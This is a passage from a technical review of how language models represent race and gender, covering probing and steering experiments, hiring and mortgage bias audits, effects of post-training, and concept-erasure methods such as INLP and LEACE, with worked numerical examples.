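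A model can represent information without using it, but the most direct evidence for this concerns truthfulness rather than demographic traits. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) took a probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B and compared the sparse-autoencoder features that aligned best with its weights to those that most affected the model's answers. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features in the overlap changed up to 27% of answers, while removing the same number from only the probe-aligned set changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a linear method could often recover a word's broader category from Qwen3 14B, but changing the hidden state along the same directions had little effect on the model's predictions.

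Researchers intervene on a direction to test whether the model uses it, but the answer might change because the intervention damaged the model rather than because it altered the representation of the trait. *CogBias* (2026) steered models along directions for cognitive biases and along 100 random directions of equal length. In all eight combinations of direction and model, the learned direction reduced bias by an amount statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the random directions. The clearest difference was a reduction of 0.116 for the learned direction against 0.087 for the random ones. Without the random directions for comparison, even a reduction of 0.087 would have looked like successful debiasing. However, the study had only 50 test samples per type of bias, so it could have missed a modest real effect.

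Random edits can produce a perfect fairness score. When Nguyen and Tan removed a random 500-dimensional subspace from Gemma, the model rejected every applicant, which eliminated the gap in admissions between racial groups.

A random direction is a weaker control when the edit removes a direction instead of adding one. In a space of 3,600 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about a sixtieth of a vector's length, so removing it changes very little. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of edit on questions about age from BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes. The unedited Qwen2.5-7B gave stereotyped answers 50.9% of the time, and removing a random direction left the rate almost unchanged at 51.0%. Removing the difference in means between stereotyped and other answers lowered it to 43.0%, while removing the first principal component raised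 it to 54.4%.

The difference in means had an effect that the random direction did not, but the entire drop came from the model choosing "unknown" more often, so it was not a direction for age stereotypes. Li and colleagues also used gradients to calculate which direction would most affect the model's preference between the stereotyped answer and the other answer. Across BBQ's eleven categories, the difference in means was almost at right angles to that direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.016.

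A better placebo resembles the real comparison in everything except the trait. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their analysis with pairs of names from the same racial group. The difference in means was much smaller, and steering with it was much less effective at turning approvals into denials. So swapping just any two names does not have the same effect.

Researchers can also test whether a direction works on prompts unlike those it came from. Karvonen and Marks took directions from short synthetic scenarios, and editing them reduced bias on real CVs, including when a college name was the only signal of race. But Nguyen and Tan's admissions subspace did no better than a random one when they rewrote the same applicant profiles as bulleted lists, so the subspace represents race in at most one kind of prompt.

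### Is one direction enough?

One direction captures much, but not all, of binary gender in word vectors. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) analysed differences between gendered word pairs in three sets of word vectors. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the first five for nearly 80%. Removing only the first component brought "direct bias" close to zero, which is almost guaranteed by definition because they measure direct bias as a word's projection onto the gender direction. Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test did not fall proportionately, which suggests that stereotyped associations also involve other dimensions.

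Researchers usually need more than one direction for race because they compare more than two groups. Two groups' averages differ along a single line, while the averages of four groups can differ along three independent directions. That is far fewer than the 500 dimensions Nguyen and Tan used for Gemma. That size worked best in their edits, but this doesn't establish how many dimensions are needed to represent race in the model.

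*Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, which Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, reports the broadest test of whether models represent such traits linearly. They used final-layer vectors from 11 model families and eight datasets covering gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and other traits. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network with one hidden layer to predict which groups a text concerned. If the models represented the traits in a strongly non-linear way, the neural network should have done better.

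Overall, the linear classifier outperformed the neural network by a statistically significant but tiny margin (0.079 standard deviations). The neural network can represent everything a linear classifier can, so its small deficit probably comes from training difficulties or overfitting. The result supports using linear methods, but the study finds a separate direction for each group and does not test whether the language models use those directions.

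Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the linear classifier scored 0.97 or more for gender in short biographies, where the labels came from pronouns. It scored between 0.11 and 0.23 for the groups targeted in a dataset of implicit hate speech, and the neural network was hardly any better. Schröder and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels are part of the reason, since some hate-speech datasets label every group that a text mentions and others label only the group under attack.

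However, the neural network did better on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as the other two hate-speech datasets, and it kept this advantage when the researchers tested the same classifiers on other datasets. It also did better with Llama-3.2-1B, though not consistently with other Llama models. Another exception was a dataset of tweets labelled for African American English, on which training failed for many models and OpenAI's embedding models, usually the best in the study, did no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that information about dialect may be lost before the last layer. If so, a race direction estimated from that layer could miss dialect, one of the proxies it is supposed to capture.

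## Do models that give fair answers still hold biased associations?

Most language models in everyday use have gone through post-training, the instruction tuning and preference training that follow a model's initial training on text. Researchers call a model without post-training a base model. Developers use post-training partly to prevent discriminatory answers. It might do this by removing biased associations, such as one between Black applicants and unpaid loans. Or the associations might remain in the hidden states while later layers keep them from affecting the answer, in which case an unusual prompt or further training could make the answers biased again.

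Finding group information inside a model does not show which of these has happened. A model has to represent the names it reads, and names carry information about race. The association is biased only if the model also links the group to something like creditworthiness or competence. To tell whether post-training caused the result, researchers need to compare the model with its base version.

### Equal approval rates for mortgages

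Tripathy and Buckmann tested the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. The model's confidence in its decisions did not differ significantly between the groups. Approvals rose with credit scores, so the model was not answering at random.

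The length of the average difference between the two groups' hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal, learns to ignore it, and finally suppresses it as a "fail-safe".

These lengths are hard to interpret on their own, because hidden states also tend to get longer as layers add to the residual stream. The difference was about 1% of the hidden state's length both at layer 24, where the difference began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The final drop may occur because Gemma models rescale the last hidden state before computing word probabilities, which shrinks everything in it, including any difference between groups. Suppressing the racial difference should also have made the paired states point in more similar directions,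 but their directions were slightly less similar in the last layer than in earlier ones.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took 32 approved applicants with White-associated names and steered their hidden states towards those of applicants with Black-associated names. Adding 40 times the average difference between the two groups' hidden states in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction was much less effective. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, steering was more effective on applicants with Black-associated names. Llama-3.1-8B stopped giving coherent answers when steered. All three models had treated the two groups equally before steering.

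The contrast between Gemma and Qwen is hard to reconcile with the idea that both models learned the same stereotype from text and then suppressed it, because a shared link between Black-associated names and credit risk should push decisions the same way in both. In Gemma, steering in either direction also turned few denials into approvals. Part of the asymmetry may therefore be a general tendency of Gemma to deny an application when something disturbs its hidden states.

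Tripathy and Buckmann also inserted the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, and 10 times that vector was enough to reverse every approval. They take this as evidence that the growing difference in late layers is meaningful signal rather than noise. But the layer-46 vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same multiple makes a larger change to the activations. They also found no recognisable racial feature with sparse autoencoders, so it is unclear what the vector represents.

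### What large steering effects can show

Changing the name on an application changed almost no decisions. By definition, this change moves the hidden state by the average difference, while the steering experiments used 5 to 40 times that difference. If the difference is about 1% of the hidden state's length, the largest edits added a vector about 40% as long as the hidden state. An ordinary application would be unlikely to produce such a state.

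Suppose that a model approves any application with a score above zero, that a typical approved applicant scores 2, and that a Black-associated name lowers the score by 0.06. The applicant then scores 1.94 and still gets the mortgage. If steering multiplies the effect by 40, the score falls to −0.4 and the application is denied. Steering has then magnified a real effect that matters only for applicants very close to the threshold. Alternatively, the name might have no effect at its natural size, and the model's non-linear layers might respond differently to extreme states. The experiments are compatible with both explanations, so they identify something that could change a decision without showing that it normally does.

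The within-race placebo tests partly answer this objection. Steering was much less effective in them, which makes it less likely that any difference between names would have the same effect if multiplied by 40. However, the placebo vectors were also shorter, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push. They were almost bound to be shorter, because the order of two names from the same group is arbitrary and the differences largely cancel when averaged. A fairer test would scale the placebo vectors to the length of the racial one, but Tripathy and Buckmann do not report doing so.

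Tripathy and Buckmann's results are better evidence that the model is vulnerable to manipulation than that it is biased in normal use. They could also make it favour White-associated names by rewording the instructions or fine-tuning it slightly. They acknowledge that the role of instruction tuning is unclear, so post-training may or may not be why the model originally treated the names equally. The base version of Gemma offers no useful comparison because it approved every application regardless of credit risk.

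### Expertise scores and the answers users receive

A link between group membership and competence would be clearer evidence of bias than a difference between names. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their expertise vector is the difference between the mean hidden state for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and the mean for sentences typical of a novice. A hidden state's expertise score is how far it lies along this vector.

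To check that the vector affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the models' hidden states while the models answered questions about 20 professions. This made the answers harder to read, as measured by two standard formulas based on sentence length and vocabulary. Subtracting the vector made them simpler. The edits were large, at 5 to 10 times the average gap between expert and novice sentences.

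The vector also affected hiring decisions on 111 CVs for an IT job, a task adapted from Karvonen and Marks. Adding it raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. In Gemma-2-9B, only subtracting it had an effect. The candidates Llama-3-8B rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so the score is a doubtful measure of perceived competence in that model.

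Fuentes and Mueller then added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman" to each question. Gemma-2-2B's expertise scores were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B's scores were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers changed with income but hardly changed with race or gender, even though the models' internal scores differed by both race and gender.

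These gaps do not follow a single familiar stereotype, and changing the wording can shift a hidden state along many directions at once. Reading level is also a crude measure of equal treatment, because an answer could be condescending or leave out useful detail without using shorter words or sentences.

The detailed hiring results show no significant difference between demographic groups in either hiring rates or internal signals, although the paper's main text states that the internal signals differed. For Gemma-2-9B, for example, hiring rates ranged from 76.6% to 80.2% across combinations of race and gender, and average expertise scores ranged only from 67.0 to 67.3.

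Fuentes and Mueller also compared the models with their base versions. Instruction tuning generally raised expertise scores but left the order of the groups mostly unchanged, so these hidden gaps probably came from the initial training. The visible gap in reading level between high-income and low-income users appeared only after instruction tuning, so post-training apparently created it.

### Fine-tuning against gender stereotypes

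The most direct comparison of what a model represents with what it writes is *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuations described the person as a woman or a man. They also measured where the same openings fell along a gender direction in the hidden states. Using the same text for both measurements removes one common reason that intrinsic measures (of representations) and extrinsic measures (of outputs) disagree.

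For each profession, their measure of bias in the output is

bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

which runs from −1 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.90 for "electrician", so its electricians were nearly always men. Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than 12,000 examples meant to reduce gender bias, and the score moved to −0.17. The professions also became less spread out along the gender direction, but still more than along random directions. Their order from most female to most male stayed much the same. The fine-tuning had weakened the internal association without removing it.

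To test whether the direction contributed to the stereotyped text, they removed it from the original model's hidden states. An overall measure of gender stereotyping across professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as after fine-tuning. The model was therefore using information along this direction when it wrote about electricians and nurses. This is stronger evidence than a large steering effect because the edit only removed information the model had already computed.

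Bouchouchi and colleagues could also bring the stereotypes back by instructing the fine-tuned model to describe people as speakers in the 1950s would have, reflecting the gender roles of the time. They treat this as evidence that fine-tuning controls the expression of bias instead of removing knowledge. But a model with no stereotypes of its own should also be able to follow that instruction if it knows something about the 1950s. Their results on bedtime stories are more worrying, because fine-tuning failed to reduce bias there even though the prompts did not ask for stereotypes. It had reduced bias in the short openings and in reading exercises for English learners.

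This experiment tests an extra round of debiasing, because its models had already been through their developers' post-training. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of models that process both images and text. In this comparison, the models' answers were more male than their internal associations. When the input left a worker's gender unclear, some or most of the models represented florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female internally but answered "male" when forced to choose. The reverse never occurred. The asymmetry was already present in the base model and became stronger with post-training.

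### The current direction of hiring bias

In many recent models, racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions have reversed. If post-training only hid old stereotypes, these gaps should have shrunk towards zero instead. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited candidates with White-associated names to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. A field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

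None of the 13 later models, released between March 2024 and April 2026, significantly favoured White-associated names. Nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

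GPT-oss-120b's racial gap was only 0.16 points, but swapping the name changed its decision in 2,803 pairs, or about 12%. Swapping the name changed 1.5% of Gemma's mortgage decisions. Some of these changes may be due to features of the names other than race, since two names from the same racial group could also produce different answers.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no base models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) raises the same possibility. It tested six models on three decision tasks, looking for biases that the models do not mention in their explanations. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The paper notes that a clean test of overcorrection would compare base models with their post-trained versions.

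Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made that comparison. They tested 29 models, including ten matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The CVs stated gender, race and disability outright, and models may respond differently to this than to names alone.

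Across the 20 instruction-tuned models, a woman had 13% higher odds of selection than an otherwise identical man, which means she would be chosen about 53 times out of 100 if the two competed directly. A Black candidate had 8% higher odds than a White one, and a disabled candidate had 6% lower odds than a non-disabled one. Wang and colleagues compare these figures with experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, but gave women 4% more than men.

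In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. But the base models had barely responded to demographics or qualifications, and post-training also increased the weight on work experience more than fourfold. Relative to the effect of one year's work experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates therefore changed much less, and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank.

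| Stated trait | Effect on log-odds, base models | Effect on log-odds, after post-training | Equivalent in years of experience, base models | Equivalent in years of experience, after post-training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −0.37 | −0.22 |

Relative to the effect of experience, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by at most about a fifth, and the disability penalty fell by about 40%. Most of the amplification therefore comes from the models responding more strongly to everything on the CV. The larger effects still matter to applicants because they change who gets the job, but they are not good evidence that post-training made demographic traits much more important relative to qualifications.

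Wang and colleagues also examined how post-training changed the hidden states of Olmo-3-32B. They changed one label at a time, such as "non-disabled" to "disabled", and measured how far this moved the last token's hidden state towards the answer that selects the candidate. They then subtracted the base model's result from the instruction-tuned model's. This difference was near zero in early layers for all three traits. By the final layer it was +0.267 for gender, +0.440 for race and −0.083 for disability. These results show roughly where the different treatment becomes visible, but they don't identify its cause, because at the final layer the measurement is almost the same thing as the model's answer.

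Wang and colleagues point to Olmo-3's public post-training data as a possible cause. In its safety examples, content advocating equality was 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This imbalance fits their results, but they did not test the explanation by retraining a model on more balanced data.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) found smaller and less consistent effects of post-training on race and gender bias. On average, post-training made models about 1.1–1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants, and a few models accounted for much of the change. Gemma 3's penalty for Black applicants fell from 7.1% to 0.2%, while Nemotron Nano 3's advantage for women grew from 3.3% to 9.8%. Post-training consistently strengthened bias against older applicants. It can therefore reduce, reverse or worsen a bias, depending on the model and the group.

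### When a model reads "black" as a colour

A model can look less biased when questioned about race explicitly than when questioned indirectly. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on both kinds of question. In the explicit prompt, the model had to say how far it agreed with a statement linking "black" to, for example, a revolver. In the implicit prompt, which didn't mention race, it had to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

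Post-training lowered the rate of biased answers on explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, where random matching would give 50%, it raised the rate from 64.1% to 91.4%. When Sun and colleagues replaced the words "black" and "white" with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the association reversed, and the post-trained model matched the Black-associated names with the negative words only 38.5% of the time.

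One explanation is that the post-trained model read the two words as colours. When the researchers stated that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as before. They then copied hidden states for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a word referred to race or colour. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, states from the post-trained version made "color" the more likely answer, while states from the base version favoured neither answer by much.

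The 91.4% is harder to interpret because revolvers are often black, so a model that pairs "revolver" with "black" may be matching an object to its colour rather than associating revolvers with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it does not show that the model holds a hidden racial stereotype.

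They propose that post-training reduces stereotyped answers only when the model represents a question as being about race. To test this, they replaced the hidden states for "black" and "white" in Llama 3 8B Instruct with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". Biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as racial terms lowered the rate to 42.4%, but some of the training text also described racial disparities at work, which could have reduced stereotyped answers by itself.

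Making race easier for the model to recognise reduced stereotyped answers, whereas concept erasure aims to make race harder to recognise. If a safeguard depends on recognising race, erasing that information could disable it. Sun and colleagues tested only two ambiguous words in one family of models, and the names they used did not produce the same problem.

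## How is a demographic direction removed, and what is guaranteed?

Concept erasure alters a model's hidden states, but not its weights, so that a classifier can no longer use them to predict a given concept, such as race. A researcher fits a formula once, on texts labelled by group, and then applies it to the hidden states of new texts. Early methods relied on trial and error, using probes to check how much information remained. A theorem from 2023 gave the exact condition under which no linear classifier can recover the concept, and led to a formula that meets this condition in a single calculation.

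### Projecting out one direction

The simplest edit subtracts a hidden state's projection onto a direction u of length 1:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

To remove a subspace, the researcher subtracts the projection of each state h onto it, which gives h′ = (I − P)h, where P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace. This moves each state to the nearest point that has no component in the subspace.

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues used this edit to remove the gender component from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral. They also made those vectors equally far from the two words in each male-female pair.

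After the edit, no classifier can use the component along u, but the groups may still differ along other directions. In the toy model of engineers and nurses, where 90% of men are engineers and 90% of women are nurses, the true gender axis is (1, 0). Removing it leaves the occupation coordinate, which averages 0.8 for men and −0.8 for women. With normally distributed noise of variance 1, a probe using only this coordinate still classifies gender correctly 77% of the time.

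### Repeating the probe and the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked direction with a loop called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the group from the hidden states, and call its weights w.
2. Project out those weights: h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited states, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the larger group.

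After step 2, w · h′ is zero for every state, so the old probe gives the same answer for all of them. The vectors whose dot product with w is zero form the nullspace of w, hence the name. After 35 rounds on GloVe, an older set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

One round is often not enough, because a probe's weights may not point along the difference between the groups. In an earlier example, the groups' averages differed by (2, 0), but correlated noise made the best probe weights proportional to (1, −0.8). If the groups are equally large and the noise is normal with variance 1, that probe classifies 95% of cases correctly. Projecting out its weights leaves one dimension, in which a new probe still classifies 68% correctly. A second round would remove that last dimension. Projecting out (1, 0)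 instead would have equalised the groups' averages in one step and kept the second coordinate.

### An adversarial game

In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the best subspace directly instead of removing one probe after another. They set up a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P: sum over all texts of loss(y, θ · (I − P)h)

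Here y is the group label, and P may remove at most k dimensions. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the prediction error and adjusts P to increase it. At the solution, P removes the k dimensions whose loss most increases the error of the best possible probe. The researcher has to choose k, ideally the smallest number that leaves the probe no better than guessing.

Searching over projections is awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The practical version, R-LACE, therefore also allows weighted averages of projections. It alternates between slightly improving the probe and slightly improving the projection.

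If the probe is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution that removes a single direction, the covariance between the hidden states and the labels. INLP would first remove the direction of the regression weights, which is generally different. In the example above, the covariance points along (1, 0) and the regression weights along (1, −0.8). Ravfogel and colleagues use this difference to prove that INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. For classification, they found no exact formula, so R-LACE searches for a good solution by gradient descent.

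### When can no linear classifier recover the group?

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines representations as linearly guarded if no linear predictor of the demographic attribute achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is one example. The paper proves that linear guardedness depends only on the average representation of each demographic group.

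For any set of hidden states and group labels, the following statements are equivalent:

- The hidden states linearly guard the group.
- Every group has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden states has zero covariance with every group label.
- Every linear score computed from the hidden states has the same average in every group.

Equal means are sufficient because they ensure that any linear predictor does no better than a constant guess. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that person's group cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). For a linear predictor, this average is also the prediction at the group's mean. If all groups share one mean, the replacement is the same for everyone and is therefore a constant guess.

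For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. Then a tiny change to the weights can't lower the loss, so the slope of the loss must be zero. For the weights that predict group i, that slope is

pᵢ × (overall mean − mean of group i) = −Cov(h, zᵢ)

where pᵢ is the group's share of the data and zᵢ is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The slope is zero only if the group's mean equals the overall mean, which is also when the covariance is zero.

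The theorem explains why a single projection can replace many rounds of INLP. With two groups, removing the difference in means makes the averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer tell the groups apart. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that one such projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on the Word Embedding Association Test. With more than two groups, the projection must remove every direction along which the means differ.

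### The smallest change that works

Many edits satisfy the theorem. An edit of the form r(h) = Ah + b guards the group exactly when A turns the covariance between states and labels into zero, and multiplying every hidden state by zero would do that. Belrose and colleagues therefore derived the edit that moves the states the least. They call it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

r(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

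Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W "whitens" the states, giving them variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Q projects onto the directions that covary with the labels after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of each state that carries linear information about the group.

With two groups, the formula becomes simpler:

r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

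where δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The fraction in brackets is a group score whose weights are proportional to those of a least-squares probe. LEACE uses the probe to decide how far to move a state, and moves it along the difference in means.

In the example with correlated noise, suppose the overall mean is (0, 0). Projecting out (1, 0) turns a state (x, y) into (0, y), and LEACE turns it into (0.8y, y). Both edits equalise the groups' averages. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, so it changes the states less. The average squared distance between old and new states is 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for the projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same if the states have mean zero and are already white.

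A researcher who knows the group for every new text can make a smaller edit by subtracting that group's mean and adding the overall mean. In this example, the size of that edit is only 1. LEACE requires group labels only for the texts used to fit it.

"Smallest" here refers to average squared distance, and the same formula is optimal however one weights the coordinates. This distance does not account for which information is useful. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that LEACE is not guaranteed to preserve occupation if gender and occupation overlap.

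Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, also require the edit to leave the covariance between the states and a chosen task label unchanged. This helps less when a developer trains a new linear classifier on the edited states. They prove that edits removing the same directions lead to identical predictions if the classifier has no penalty on large weights. The choice between such edits matters when the rest of the network stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model.

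LEACE also removes fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's representations, it removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

An edit at one layer leaves later layers free to compute the concept again. Concept scrubbing, also from Belrose and colleagues, applies LEACE at every layer. The order of the steps matters:

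1. Run the labelled texts up to the input of the first layer and fit LEACE there.
2. Apply the edit to those hidden states immediately.
3. Pass the edited states through the layer, fit a new LEACE edit on the result, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting all the edits on the original model and then applying them together might not work. Each edit changes the states that later layers receive, so the later edits would have been fitted to states that no longer occur.

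The researchers tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia models. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. LLaMA 13B needed 0.66 bits per byte both originally and after they removed random subspaces of the same size, but 1.84 after LEACE. An orthogonal projection that also guarantees guardedness raised the figure to 3.26, which is worse than the 2.90 needed to predict tokens from their overall frequency alone.

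"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" concludes that language models rely heavily on part of speech and that LEACE does less collateral damage than projection. The comparison is convincing, but LEACE still does some damage. After LEACE, the two largest Pythia models needed 3.57 and 3.20 bits per byte to predict text, compared with 2.66 for a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Because they did worse than this baseline, the models probably lost more than their knowledge of grammar.

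Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can also lengthen hidden states. In early experiments, the states in some models grew until the output was no longer a valid number. Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. Both matrices meet the theorem's condition, so any mixture of them does too.

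These experiments did not involve race or gender, and the researchers call for tests on narrower concepts. Karvonen and Marks see a practical obstacle because labels for every token are often unavailable for current models.

### Editing to a neutral value

Suppose two groups' hidden states average 6 and 10 along a direction u, and one applicant's state has the value 9.5. Projecting out u sets this value to 0. The groups are only 4 apart, but 0 is 6 below the lower average, so later layers receive a state unlike almost any they have processed before.

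Affine concept editing sets the value to a chosen neutral point instead of zero:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + bu

If b is the midpoint between the two averages, the applicant's value along u becomes 8, a change of 1.5 instead of the 9.5 that results from setting it to 0. Everyone else's value also becomes 8, so it no longer distinguishes the groups. Setting all values to 0 would remove the same information. A newly trained linear classifier could compensate for the difference by adjusting its constant term, but the later layers of an already trained language model cannot.

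Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, introduced the method to control whether models refuse requests. They argue that the zero point has no special meaning, because typical hidden states lie far from it and most behaviours are present to some degree. Their general formula is

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(h₀) + αr

where proj is the projection onto r, the difference between the two groups' means, and h₀ is a reference state. They use the average state for texts without the behaviour as the reference. In the example, a reference of 6 gives 6 for α = 0, 10 for α = 1 and 8 for α = 0.5.

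Compliance is a natural baseline for refusal, but gender has no such baseline. Using the women's average as the reference would make the model treat everyone as a woman. Karvonen and Marks therefore use the midpoint between the group averages when they edit a model's race and gender directions in hiring decisions, and they apply the edit to every token at every layer. In preliminary tests, setting the values along these directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest this may be because Gemma-3's hidden states have exceptionally large norms.

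The theorem does not cover their edit, because they compute the direction by dividing the difference in means by each coordinate's standard deviation. In the earlier example of this scaling, the groups differed by (10, 1), and the scaled direction was (0.1, 1). Fixing the value along that direction leaves the groups' averages differing by about (9.8, −0.98). This difference is small compared with the first coordinate's standard deviation of 100, so a probe could distinguish the groups only weakly.

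### Averaging over groups within a subspace

Nguyen and Tan extended the idea from one direction to the race subspaces that they had found with distributed alignment search. Their edit keeps everything outside the subspace and replaces everything inside it with an average over applicants of all races:

h′ = (I − P)h + Ph̄

where h̄ is the average hidden state. For a single direction and two equally large groups, this is the same as affine editing to the midpoint. With unequal groups the result depends on the mix. If three quarters of the applicants belong to the group that averages 10, everyone's value becomes 9 instead of 8.

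Setting the race subspace to a neutral value by averaging is safer than projecting it out, though not always more effective. In the hiring task, projecting it out made Gemma 2B reject every applicant, while averaging raised the acceptance rate by only 2.3 percentage points. In university admissions, both edits left the model usable, and projecting out reduced differences between racial groups by 81%, compared with 58% for averaging.

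Averaging guarantees linear guardedness only if the subspace contains all the differences between the groups' means. Distributed alignment search selects a subspace where interventions change the model's answers, so the subspace may not contain all of these differences.

### What the guarantee leaves open

LEACE equalises the groups' means in the data used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this equality is not guaranteed in new data. A probe trained on the fitting data will perform at chance by construction, so only a test on other texts is informative. Texts in a different format can cause larger problems. When Nguyen and Tan applied their admissions subspace to profiles written as bulleted lists, averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

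Groups with the same average score can also be accepted at different rates. Suppose that half of group A scores −1 and half scores 1, while a quarter of group B scores −3 and the rest score 1. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0 accepts 50% of A and 75% of B. If the groups are equally large, guessing that everyone above the cut-off belongs to B and everyone below it belongs to A would be right 62.5% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about expected loss rather than the number of correct guesses.

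A person's group can also remain detectable among people with the same occupation. In the toy model, removing the difference in means leaves one dimension, in which men and women both average zero. But female engineers average 1.41 in that dimension and male engineers 0.16, while female nurses average −0.16 and male nurses −1.41. Anyone who knows a person is an engineer can therefore still use the edited state to help infer gender.

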